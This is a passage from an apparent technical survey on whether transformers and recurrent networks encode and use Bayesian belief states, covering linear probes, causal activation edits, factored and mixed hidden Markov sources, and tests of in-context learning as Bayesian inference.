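The same method works for the five-factor networks. Each sub-token of a Mess3 factor appears in 144 of the 432 tokens. The average score of those 144 tokens is the sub-token's log-probability plus a constant shared by the factor's three sub-tokens. Putting the three averages into the formula gives the belief about that factor. Shai and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to whether the network stores predictive information jointly or factor by factor.

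The objection is weaker for the original Mess3 network, with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. Its token probabilities range from 0.12 to 0.77, and the logarithm is noticeably nonlinear over that range. By a rough calculation, the best formula of this kind has a mean squared error of 0.001 averaged over the three states, or 0.004 summed over them. The probe of Shai and colleagues had an error of 0.0004 on the final residual stream, so it must have relied on something besides the scores.

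The objection does not apply to Random-Random-XOR or to the mixture of two Mess3 processes that Ray and colleagues used, because different beliefs in these processes can give the same next-token probabilities. Nor does it apply to the fractal that Piotrowski and colleagues found between attention and the MLP, because its shape differs from that of the final prediction. These results show that networks contain more than their next prediction, but we still need interventions to find out whether they use this extra information.

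### Reading the belief off recent tokens

A probe can also decode the belief from the input. In a process that forgets quickly, the belief depends mostly on the last few tokens, and even a transformer with random weights mixes those tokens into its residual stream.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared trained networks with this baseline. The networks were two-layer transformers trained on HMMs with four states and six tokens. The HMMs came in three versions, whose tokens reveal the state clearly, moderately or barely. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs well, with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. The table gives the remaining error as the average relative entropy between the correct and recovered beliefs.

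| How well tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens, no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and a plain list of the last four tokens did better than both the trained and untrained networks. In the earlier experiments, untrained networks did much worse than trained ones.

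Part of the explanation may be that these networks had little training. They saw only 1,200 different sequences, and training stopped once the loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the version with the least informative tokens, a network could meet that target without using its context, because even knowing the hidden state exactly would improve the next prediction by only 0.019 nats over always giving the average token frequencies (calculated from the published matrices). The failures in that version are therefore weak evidence about beliefs.

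X also intervened, replacing the activation at one position with the average activation of contexts in a chosen state. With tokens that clearly indicated the state, this brought the output closer to that state's token probabilities, reducing the relative entropy from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for a wrong state increased it to 0.938. With barely informative tokens, the averages for the right and wrong states had almost the same effect. However, the replacement apparently came after the last layer, where changing the activation can affect only the prediction at that position.

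### A good fit with no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a causal test on the original Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues. They fitted an ordinary linear probe, used its directions to shift the represented belief towards a chosen target, and checked whether the output changed to what the target belief implies.

The ordinary probe decoded the belief almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00009, but moving the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave a probe with an error of 0.004, about forty times as large, but edits along its directions changed the output mostly as they should. The mean squared difference between the edited and the correct output was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe. A third method searches directly for directions along which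 swapping activations between two runs changes the output correctly. It found a plane fairly close to the ridge probe's and nearly at right angles to the ordinary probe's.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If we use the principal components of the activations as coordinates, the ordinary weight on each component is

(covariance of the component with the belief) / (variance of the component).

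A component that hardly varies can therefore get an enormous weight if it is even slightly correlated with the belief. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator. In the Mess3 network, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 92 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not determine why it correlates with the belief. LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the output, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and so leaves one direction without any variation. The component is probably that direction, in which case most of the probe's weight was on rounding error.

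Testing the ordinary probe on new sequences would not have revealed the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the sequences, the ordinary probe's error was still a tenth of the ridge probe's, but the ordinary probe still had no effect.

But the test can't show whether the network uses a belief to compute its predictions. The edits were at the final LayerNorm, and only a matrix multiplication separates that point from the output scores. Directions that don't feed into the scores can't affect the predictions there, even if earlier layers used them. The plane where edits worked is probably just the plane of the output scores. The ridge probe's fractal was visibly distorted, and its error of 0.004 is about the error that the score formula gives in this setting.

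An ordinary probe can find directions that the network ignores. Ridge regression isn't a general solution, because its penalty can make a probe miss directions that the network uses. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that one can rescale any part of a representation, and adjust whatever reads it, without changing what the network computes. They shrank one part of an exactly stored belief to 3 per cent of its size. An ordinary probe still recovered that part with an R² of 0.954, but a ridge probe's R² was 0.139.

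### Adding up evidence about a fixed cause

The most detailed causal account so far concerns a hidden variable that doesn't change as evidence arrives. Suppose the variable is + or −, and each token, also + or −, matches it with probability p. By Bayes' rule, each + token adds λ = log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of +, and each − token subtracts λ.

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) states the general identity that the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add up, and the sigmoid function turns the total back into a probability. Each piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the current belief, so attention, which adds up contributions from separate tokens, suits this updating well. With more than two possible values, the same holds for the log-odds between any two of them.

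Mohammadpour and Franke's task, with a hidden cause and two effects, is of this kind. Each of their 45 networks had 4,051 parameters, two layers and a 16-dimensional residual stream. Each of the three contexts had its own six tokens. When the cause comes last in a group of three tokens, the network has to predict it from both effects.

For each network, the researchers held out one of the three contexts. The network saw that context's tokens in training but was never trained to predict the cause after both effects in that context. The researchers used 15 random seeds for each choice of held-out context, which gave the 45 networks. On the held-out cases, the networks' predictions were about ten times as far from the correct probabilities as on average, but still far better than a random baseline. The networks had evidently learned something about combining evidence that carried over from the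 other two contexts.

Only one of the two attention layers was useful, and its weights depended only on position. It roughly averaged the two tokens, each contributing about 0.55 times what it contributes alone. Because two effects that both point to + give the same average as one, the resulting belief coordinate had only three values, for evidence that favours +, favours − or is balanced. The correct log-odds have five values: 0, ±λ and ±2λ.

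The missing count came mostly from the final LayerNorm. Each token's vector also encodes which of the three variables the token belongs to, and the vectors for the three variables sum to zero. The average of any two is therefore minus one half of the third, which makes the residual vector shorter after two tokens than after one. LayerNorm divides by the vector's spread, so it magnifies the belief coordinate more when the vector is shorter. In the held-out contexts, the vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the others, and the log-odds after two agreeing effects fell short of 2λ.

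To test whether the belief coordinate works as a belief, Mohammadpour and Franke changed it directly after the attention step that computes it. One number should then control two predictions at once. If q is the probability that the cause is + and r the probability that the unseen effect is +, Bayes' rule requires

2r − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The next table gives the correct values for p = 0.8 when the network has seen one effect, a +, and the experimenter adds multiples of λ.

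| Amount added to the log-odds | Probability that the cause is + | Probability that the other effect is + |
|---|---|---|
| −2λ | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| −λ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| λ | 0.941 | 0.765 |

The networks followed this relation across the range of edits, most accurately for p = 0.9. Changing the belief coordinate by one unit moved the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than λ. After two effects, the same edit had a larger impact, by about the factor expected from LayerNorm's magnification.

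This is stronger evidence than the edits at the end of the Mess3 network. The coordinate differs from the output because it doesn't yet contain the count, and a single change to it moves two predictions in the right proportion. But both predictions belong to the next-token distribution at the edited position. The experiment doesn't test whether the network would update an edited belief after the next token, and the architecture makes such an update unlikely. The only useful attention layer combines the tokens themselves, so the network computes each belief afresh instead of updating the previous one.

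### Why a changing state needs more

If the hidden variable can change between tokens, log-odds no longer simply add. Suppose it switches with probability 0.1 before each new token. A probability of q for + then becomes 0.1 + 0.8q before the next token is observed. For p = 0.8, one token raises the log-odds from 0 to 1.39, and the possible switch reduces them to 1.05, a loss of 0.34. Three agreeing tokens about a fixed variable raise the log-odds to 4.16. If a switch then becomes possible, they fall to 2.07, a loss of 2.09.

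The discount on old evidence must therefore depend on how strong the current belief is. Near a belief of one half, it is close to the constrained update's fixed factor of 0.8 per step, but it is much steeper for strong beliefs. A network can pass all the tests for a fixed cause and still be unable to perform the belief update of an HMM such as Mess3, where the state changes.

### Edits that later tokens must update

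Li and colleagues tested networks on a changing state and compared the networks' predictions several tokens after an edit with exact Bayesian predictions. Their main process consists of a task variable and a three-state chain, which they call the nuisance variable because a later stage of training doesn't reward knowing it. The chain stays in its state with probability 0.85 and emits a 0 or a 1. State 1 emits a 0 with probability 0.95, state 2 emits a 1 with probability 0.95, and state 3 emits either with equal probability.

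This design avoids the output objection because two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but very different predictions for the one after it. A predictor undecided between states 1 and 2 gives equal odds for the next symbol, as does one certain of state 3. If that symbol is a 0, the first predictor should then give another 0 a probability of 0.81, while the second should still give it 0.50.

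Li and colleagues trained four-layer transformers and two-layer GRUs almost to the optimal loss. Linear probes recovered the beliefs, including the part that doesn't affect the next prediction, and did better than the same probes on an untrained network or on the last eight tokens. The researchers then took two sequences with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols, copied the nuisance belief from one to the other midway through, and ran the network on the remaining tokens. They scored the effect by dividing the change in the network's later predictions by the change in an exact Bayesian predictor's predictions after the same swap.

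For the GRUs, the ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.04 no matter how many tokens later Li and colleagues measured it. For the transformers, it was only 0.37 to 0.77 after two tokens. The researchers explain that a transformer partly recomputes the old belief from the original tokens, which remain in its context. This happened even though they had replaced the belief at every layer and every position up to the swap, which they did because the untouched parts of a transformer undo a smaller edit.

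This is the best evidence to date that a decodable belief takes part in later updating, though it is clearly stronger for recurrent networks than for transformers. The ratio measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a value of 1 doesn't prove that each later prediction was correct. When the researchers swapped only the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next prediction, the GRUs' ratio dropped to between 0.40 and 0.51 after two tokens. They attribute the drop to such swaps producing combinations that no real sequence leads to.

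The same study also gives a clear example of a belief that a network contains but doesn't use. The researchers trained the GRUs further on examples that show only which task class is correct. Afterwards, probes could still recover about half of the part of the nuisance belief that doesn't affect the next prediction, but swapping that part had only 1 per cent of its earlier effect on later predictions.

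### What a decisive edit would look like

A decisive test of factored belief updating would change the belief about one factor and then follow all the factors over several more tokens. For example, suppose the first Mess3 factor in a five-factor network has emitted 0 0 0, so the belief in its state A is 0.788. The experimenter replaces that factor's vector with the one from a second sequence, in which the first factor emitted 1 1 1 and the other four emitted the same sub-tokens as before. This changes the belief in A to 0.106 and the belief in B to 0.788. The table shows what the belief in A should be in three kinds of network if the factor then emits more 0s.

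| Further sub-tokens | Edited belief, updated by Bayes' rule | Edited belief, updated by the constrained rule | Belief recomputed from the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.808 |
| 0 0 | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.815 |

After one more 0, the network should give another 0 a probability of 0.357 if it applies Bayes' rule to the edited belief, and 0.438 if it recomputes the belief from the tokens. Those two values are easy to tell apart, but the constrained rule gives 0.364, which is very close to the value from Bayes' rule. A process with more informative tokens would separate these two rules better.

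The predictions for the other four factors should stay the same, both immediately and after further tokens. Checking this would also test causally whether the representation is factored. In a joint representation, the products of deviations for different factors have their own coordinates, and an edit to the first factor's plane leaves them unchanged. These products then no longer match the edited belief, and the next token spreads the mismatch to the other factors. If two Mess3 factors have both emitted 0 0 0 and we edit the first in this way, a 0 from the first factor alone moves the joint update's belief in the second factor's state A from 0.79 to 1.03, which is not a valid probability.

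Li and colleagues' results suggest two further requirements. The model's beliefs about one factor should be able to differ without changing the next prediction, as with their nuisance chain. Editing the belief about that factor should then have no immediate effect but the right effect later, which would rule out an edit that only changes the output. The edit also has to cover enough of the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) that a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, so an effective edit may have to change all of those layers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found that replacing a belief in a fine-tuned language model at one layer, or over only four tokens, changed few of the model's recommendations.

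A negative result from editing a transformer's decoded belief would be hard to interpret. If the edit fades, the network may not use the belief, or it may recompute the correct belief at every position and use it there. Running the same edit on a recurrent network would help, because it has no access to the earlier tokens. Swapping in activations from a sequence with different tokens but the same belief would also help, because the swap should change nothing if later steps depend only on the belief. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have run such a test on a factored network.

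## Whether predictions follow Bayes' rule when the source is unknown

In most experiments so far, a single process generated all the data, so a network could learn that process's probabilities during training. But text comes from many sources, and a reader has to work out from the words whether they belong to a recipe, a court judgment or a forum post. A belief about such data has to cover both the source and its hidden state.

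### Adding the source to the belief

Suppose one of two HMMs generates each sequence from start to finish, and the predictor isn't told which. We can treat the pair as one large HMM that contains the states of both and never moves between them. Its token matrices have two blocks on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

T^(x) = [ T₁^(x), 0 ; 0, T₂^(x) ].

The belief also has two blocks, (w₁η₁, w₂η₂). Here w₁ is the probability that source 1 is active, and η₁ is the belief about its hidden state if it is. Multiplying by T^(x) gives (w₁η₁T₁^(x), w₂η₂T₂^(x)), so each block changes only through its own matrix. Let n₁ = η₁T₁^(x)**1** be the probability that source 1 gave to the new token, and define n₂ in the same way. Normalising the whole vector then gives

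η₁' = η₁T₁^(x) / n₁ and w₁' = w₁n₁ / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂).

The belief about each source's hidden state changes as if that source were the only one. The sources interact only through the shared normaliser, which moves weight towards whichever source gave the token a higher probability. With two sources, each token adds log(n₁/n₂) to the log-odds log(w₁/w₂), where wᵢ is the weight on source i and nᵢ is the probability source i gave the token.

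The example here is an even mixture of the two Mess3 processes from earlier sections. Source 1 has α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, and source 2 has α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, so source 2's tokens indicate the hidden state more reliably and its states last longer.

| Tokens read | Weight on source 2 | Belief in A if source 1 | Belief in A if source 2 | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
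| none | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.533 |
| 0 0 | 0.632 | 0.735 | 0.975 | 0.633 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.755 | 0.788 | 0.988 | 0.683 |
| 0 1 | 0.349 | 0.316 | 0.355 | 0.336 |

The first token doesn't help identify the source, because both sources produce each token first with probability 1/3. After that, a repeated 0 makes source 2 more likely, and a change of token makes source 1 more likely.

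Independent factors all contribute to every token, so their normalisers multiply, and the predictor doesn't need to compare one factor's belief with another's. In a mixture, only one source is active, and the predictor takes a weighted sum of the sources' normalisers. Two Mess3 processes need 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 dimensions as alternative sources in a mixture. If they run side by side as factors, they need eight dimensions for a joint belief or four for separate beliefs. If each source in a mixture consists of factors, the predictor needs a separate belief for each factor of each source, plus the weights on the sources.

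Ray and colleagues tested for this structure in their mixture experiment, where a linear map recovered the full five-dimensional belief. The three entries of w₁η₁ trace out the usual Mess3 triangle, which shrinks to a point as w₁ falls to zero. Over many contexts, the vectors therefore fill a cone whose cross-sections are copies of the fractal. Ray and colleagues recovered two such cones from the activations after the third of the network's four layers.

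The network could instead have stored w₁, η₁ and η₂ in separate coordinates, which would hold the same information and also take five dimensions. No linear map can produce the cones from those coordinates, because it would have to multiply w₁ by η₁. The good fit therefore favours the weighted form, though a stronger test would also fit the same activations to the separate coordinates.

### In-context learning as inference about the source

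In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. After reading that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 continued a sentence about Marie Curie with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers which source the examples come from. In their theory, each training document comes from an HMM whose transition probabilities depend on a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model that has learned the mixture predicts

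Pr(output | prompt) = Σ over concepts of Pr(output | concept, prompt) · Pr(concept | prompt).

A prompt doesn't look like a training document. Biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so every join between examples is improbable under the correct concept too. Xie and colleagues compared how well the correct concept and each rival explain the prompt. Each example provides evidence for the correct concept, and longer examples provide more, while each join adds an error of bounded size. If the evidence exceeds the error for every rival, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially with the number of examples, and the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one.

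The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on about ten million tokens from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. It did not rise when training used only one concept, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the mixture.

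Other results show that training only loosely constrains behaviour on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50, a 16-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 85 per cent, while an LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 reached 96 per cent. Prompts differ so much from the training documents that a network can handle them badly with almost no increase in training loss.

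Calling a network Bayesian can mean that its outputs match those of a Bayesian posterior, that its activations encode the posterior, or that it computes the posterior by applying the update rule token by token. Xie and colleagues' theory and most of the later dispute concern only the outputs.

### The martingale test

The best-known evidence against the Bayesian reading comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, who tested it on exchangeable data. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items, as with repeated flips of a coin of unknown bias. The test uses the martingale property:

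Pr(item n + 1 is z | first n items) = Pr(item n + k is z | first n items), for every k.

After n items, the forecast for the next item should equal the forecast for any later one. This follows for exchangeable data because swapping items n + 1 and n + k leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged.

For a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2) probability of heads. After one head, this is 2/3. A second head would raise it to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the average forecast for the third flip is still 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If a predictor's average forecast drifts as its own samples are added to its input, its estimate is changing without new data.

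By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of sources that each draw their items independently. The coin is such a mixture, with a continuum of one-state sources.

Falck and colleagues gave language models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a list of observations and let them generate more. The researchers then checked whether the average of the generated items drifted, and whether later items were correlated with earlier ones as a Bayesian model requires. After 50 coin flips, most models passed these checks when generating 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task with patients' symptoms described in words. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5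 also shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian model's would.

Even a model that closely approximates Bayesian forecasting is likely to depart from it somewhere in a long enough continuation. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model departs from the Bayesian forecast with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is 63 per cent when p = 0.01 and m = 100. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations.

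A more basic limit is that Bayesian predictions have the martingale property when the data are exchangeable, but not in general. The exact belief update for Mess3 violates it. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, a predictor that has read one 0 assigns a probability of 0.392 to the next token being 0, 0.366 to the token after that, and 0.333 to a token far in the future. All three forecasts are correct, and they differ because the hidden state changes.

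A language model has seen little text that consists of independent coin flips and much that has patterns or changes partway through. A Bayesian predictor of such text should allow for those possibilities when it reads a list of 0s and 1s, and its forecasts would then fail the test. The results do show that the models didn't treat the data as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't matter. That is a problem for anyone who uses the models to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial, an example from Falck and colleagues. But the results can't rule out that some prior would make the forecasts Bayesian, because nobody can write down the right prior for a model trained on the internet.

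### What order sensitivity costs

The main reply comes from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that transformers aren't exactly exchangeable and ask how much this adds to the prediction loss. For a set of examples that can appear in any order, they show that

average excess loss over all orders = excess loss of the averaged forecast + a gap that is never negative,

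where the excess is relative to the Bayesian predictor. The gap is the price of using one arbitrary order. It is zero if order makes no difference.

After 256 coin flips, the prediction losses of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.020 and 0.011 bits per token higher than the Bayesian predictor's. By the standard large-sample formula, not knowing the coin's bias adds only about 0.003 bits to a Bayesian predictor's loss after 256 flips, so the models' excess is several times larger. When Chlon and colleagues averaged each model's forecasts over many orderings of the flips, the distance from the Bayesian forecast fell to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, so most of the excess at that length seems to come from sensitivity to order. On questions whose supporting passages could appear in any order, this sensitivity added 0.104 nats per token to the loss for Qwen2.5-7B but 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

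A small gap is also weak evidence when a simpler method predicts equally well. Chlon and colleagues compared the averaged forecasts with raw frequencies, which give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. After four flips, the 7B model's forecasts were 0.134 bits closer to Bayes, but after 256 there was no measurable difference. The advantage over Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count, was much smaller and absent in some settings. Laplace's rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior, so this comparison can only show which prior fits better.

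Chlon and colleagues trace the sensitivity to the order of examples to positional encodings, which represent each token's place in the sequence. Restarting the position numbers at each example in Qwen2.5-7B cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21, but raised the loss slightly. They also trained small networks from scratch, and those without positional encodings were insensitive to order, as their design guaranteed.

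Other 2025 papers treat the violations as a defect to correct or a reason for users to be cautious. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) encourages generation that doesn't depend on order and filters out text that violates the assumption. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that transformers can learn Bayesian prediction in suitable training environments but don't inherently have this ability.

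### Which prior the network learns

Training networks on known mixtures avoids the problem of the unknown prior. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each sequence had a hidden vector **v** of eight numbers and consisted of up to 16 inputs **u**, each followed by **v** · **u** plus noise. During training, **v** always came from a fixed list of M vectors that the researchers had drawn from a normal distribution.

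The Bayesian predictor for this training set is a mixture with M sources. It averages the vectors on the list, each with a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors so far) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A predictor with the full normal distribution as its prior instead performs ridge regression. It does worse on the training tasks but can solve new ones.

The transformers matched the optimal predictor for the list of training tasks when there were up to about 64 tasks, and moved towards ridge regression when there were more. Training on more sequences per task brought them closer to the predictor for the list below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, but closer to ridge regression above it, even though the predictor for the list would have had a lower training loss.

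Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for the distribution that the training tasks came from. Raventós and colleagues call predictions close to ridge regression non-Bayesian because they depart from the optimum for the training tasks themselves. The experiment shows that training can produce a broader prior than the training data contain, but it does not explain why.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They consider a memorising predictor, whose prior is the list of training tasks, and a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution behind them. They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two, and the log-odds of the memorising one as

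γN^(1−a)ΔL − (K_M^b − K_G^b) log 2.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, measured by how far their code and data can be compressed. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term and favours the generalising predictor. As N grows, the loss term can become the larger of the two, and the network starts to memorise. A longer list of tasks makes memorising more complex and reduces its advantage, so the network switches later.

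Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only γ, a and b, using some of the training runs and checkpoints. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs in other conditions, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression. It did almost as well for classification and for drawing balls from urns. In the urn task, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising, which contradicts the claim of Raventós and colleagues that networks above the threshold only move away from it. The threshold may partly reflect how long the networks are trained.

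By this account, whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, including what counts as a simple solution. This flexibility would be a weakness if researchers could choose the assumptions after seeing each result, but the successful predictions in new conditions reduce that concern. The formula also describes a different kind of inference from the block update, because its weights depend on training and stay fixed while the network reads a prompt, whereas the weights on the sources in a mixture change with every token.

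### Recovering the prior from generated text

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, question the method behind both studies. Different posteriors can give the same prediction, so comparing predictions can't always identify the posterior. Suppose one posterior puts all its weight on a fair coin, while another splits its weight equally between a coin with a 0.1 probability of heads and one with a 0.9 probability. Both give a 0.5 probability of heads on the next flip, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 under the first and 0.41 under the second.

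Their method is to have the network continue a prompt with a long sequence of flips and to record the overall fraction of heads. The first predictor's fractions would all be near 0.5, and the second's would be near 0.1 or 0.9. The fractions from many runs are samples from the posterior implied by the network's forecasts, and starting from an empty prompt gives the prior. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, both the prior and the posterior were close to the exact answers.

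Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains. The recovered posteriors showed both the shift from memorising to generalising with more tasks and the return to memorising later in training. The findings of Raventós and of Wurgaft therefore aren't artefacts of comparing single predictions. But the method relies on the kind of consistency that Falck and colleagues tested. If a model's forecasts drift as it generates, there is no single posterior to recover, because the fractions depend on where generation stops.

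### Choosing between kinds of source

A harder task is to infer what kind of rule produced the data. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) extends the design of Agarwal and colleagues' earlier HMM test to this question. In one experiment, the source is a function on 16 symbols. It is equally likely to be one of the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number and wrap around, or any of the 16! one-to-one functions. After k examples that fit a rotation, the evidence favours the rotations by a factor of 15!/(16 − k)!. The probability that the source is a rotation is therefore 0.5 after one example, 0.938 after two and 0.995 after three.

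A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the Bayesian uncertainty on average when the symbols were ordinary numbers. The error rose to 1.28 bits when the symbols changed meaning from sequence to sequence and a header gave their order. Networks up to 112 times as large also failed. The header contains all the information the Bayesian predictor needs, so the networks failed at the computation.

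The network did much better with functions that undo themselves, where 3 → 7 implies 7 → 3. It came within 0.01 bits whether or not the symbols had fixed meanings, because recognising such a function only requires matching symbols. Dalal and colleagues also tested frontier language models, which shifted towards the right kind of function but had errors about 55 times as large as the purpose-trained network's. The comparison is rough because the researchers could see only part of each model's output distribution.

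The way tokens break down into factors can also be unknown. In the five-factor experiments, each token stood for the same combination of sub-tokens throughout training, so the network could store this code in its weights. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) drew a new code for every sequence. Each of 16 labels stood for a pair of values, one from each of two independent Markov chains. The network had to infer from the sequence which labels shared a value and what the chains' probabilities were.

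The benchmark is "informed Bayes", a predictor that is given the process that generates the sequences but not the code or the probabilities in any one of them. The table shows the extra loss after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that is given a full description of the source.

| Predictor | Extra loss, bits per token |
|---|---|
| Bayes, treating the labels as one chain with no factors | 0.124 |
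| Transformers with two layers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Transformers with eight layers and more training, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Informed Bayes | 0.038 |

The small networks did no better than a predictor that ignores the factors, while the larger ones gained nearly all the benefit of finding them. This suggests that transformers can discover a factored structure in context and use it, given enough depth and training. Feder and Urbanke measured only outputs here, so it isn't known whether the larger networks keep the factors in separate subspaces.

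They also tested conditions that never occurred in training, where a Bayesian predictor should make particular mistakes. In one test, they trained networks with a fixed code for pairs and then permuted the labels without warning. Informed Bayes continues to fit two independent chains to data that no longer have that form. After 1,024 tokens, its extra loss was 2.299 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.309. In another test, they replaced the chains' transition matrices partway through a sequence. Replacing both should raise the loss by 0.345 bits, twice as much as replacing one, and it raised the transformer's loss by 0.350. These similar errors are stronger evidence than a good fit on familiar data, because training never rewarded the network for making them.

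### Counts in place of beliefs

None of these output tests shows that a network applies the update rule. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails determine the whole posterior, so a network can count both and calculate the same forecast from the totals as it would by revising a belief after every token. Feder and Urbanke similarly explain their results by proposing that attention collects statistics from the context and the feed-forward layers turn them into a forecast.

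Language models' activations also seem to encode counts more accurately than beliefs in this task. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Chlon and colleagues' linear probes recovered the number of 1s and the total number of symbols almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9998. For the smoothed frequency, which a Bayesian predictor would output, R² was 0.926 and 0.801. Patching a small learned subspace in a late layer of the Qwen model moved its forecast 88 per cent of the way to the one for a different count, while patching random subspaces had no such effect. The learned subspace therefore affects the output, but at that depth it may contain the finished forecast instead of the counts used to compute it.

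A mixture of Mess3 processes is a better test of belief updating because all three tokens are equally common in both sources in the long run, so a network has to use the order of the tokens, not just their counts. Ray and colleagues showed that their network encodes the weighted beliefs, but the question of how it computes them remains.

An edit like the one proposed above for factored networks could help answer this question. Suppose the network has read 0 0 0, and an experimenter swaps the weights of the two sources, lowering the weight on source 2 from 0.755 to 0.245. After another 0, that weight should be 0.364 if the network updates the edited weights, or 0.845 if it recomputes them from the tokens.

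## Evidence from language models and natural text

The process that generates natural text is unknown, so researchers have no exact belief to compare with a probe's output and cannot calculate what an edit should do ten tokens later. Some researchers therefore plant a hidden variable in otherwise ordinary text, or give a language model a small inference problem with a known answer. Others use more natural text without a correct belief for comparison.

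### A hidden variable planted in text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the Mess3 experiments. Jerpelea used a language model, Gemma-2-2B, to generate 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, and steered it at every token by adding one of eight directions to its residual stream. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions that were nearly at right angles to each other.

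A hidden chain of eight states, arranged in a ring, determined which direction was active. At each token the chain stayed where it was with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so it spent about 20 tokens in each state. Jerpelea could also calculate the writing model's next-token probabilities under each direction. That is enough for an exact belief update, with

T^(x)(i, j) = T(i, j) · Pr(x | text so far, direction j).

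The update rule is the same as in Mess3, but this matrix is different at every step because it depends on all the text so far.

Jerpelea then trained a 12-layer transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on the documents alone. At the best layer, a linear probe predicted the exact belief with an R² of 0.49. The probe gave the most weight to the true state 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76.2 per cent for the exact belief. However, the exact belief uses the writing model's probabilities, which the transformer was not given.

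The steering added only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token. By Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a guess can be with a given amount of information, an accuracy of 57.7 per cent among eight equally likely states requires at least 0.57 nats. The student must therefore have combined at least roughly six to twelve tokens. This makes a window of three or four tokens implausible, but a window of twenty is still plausible.

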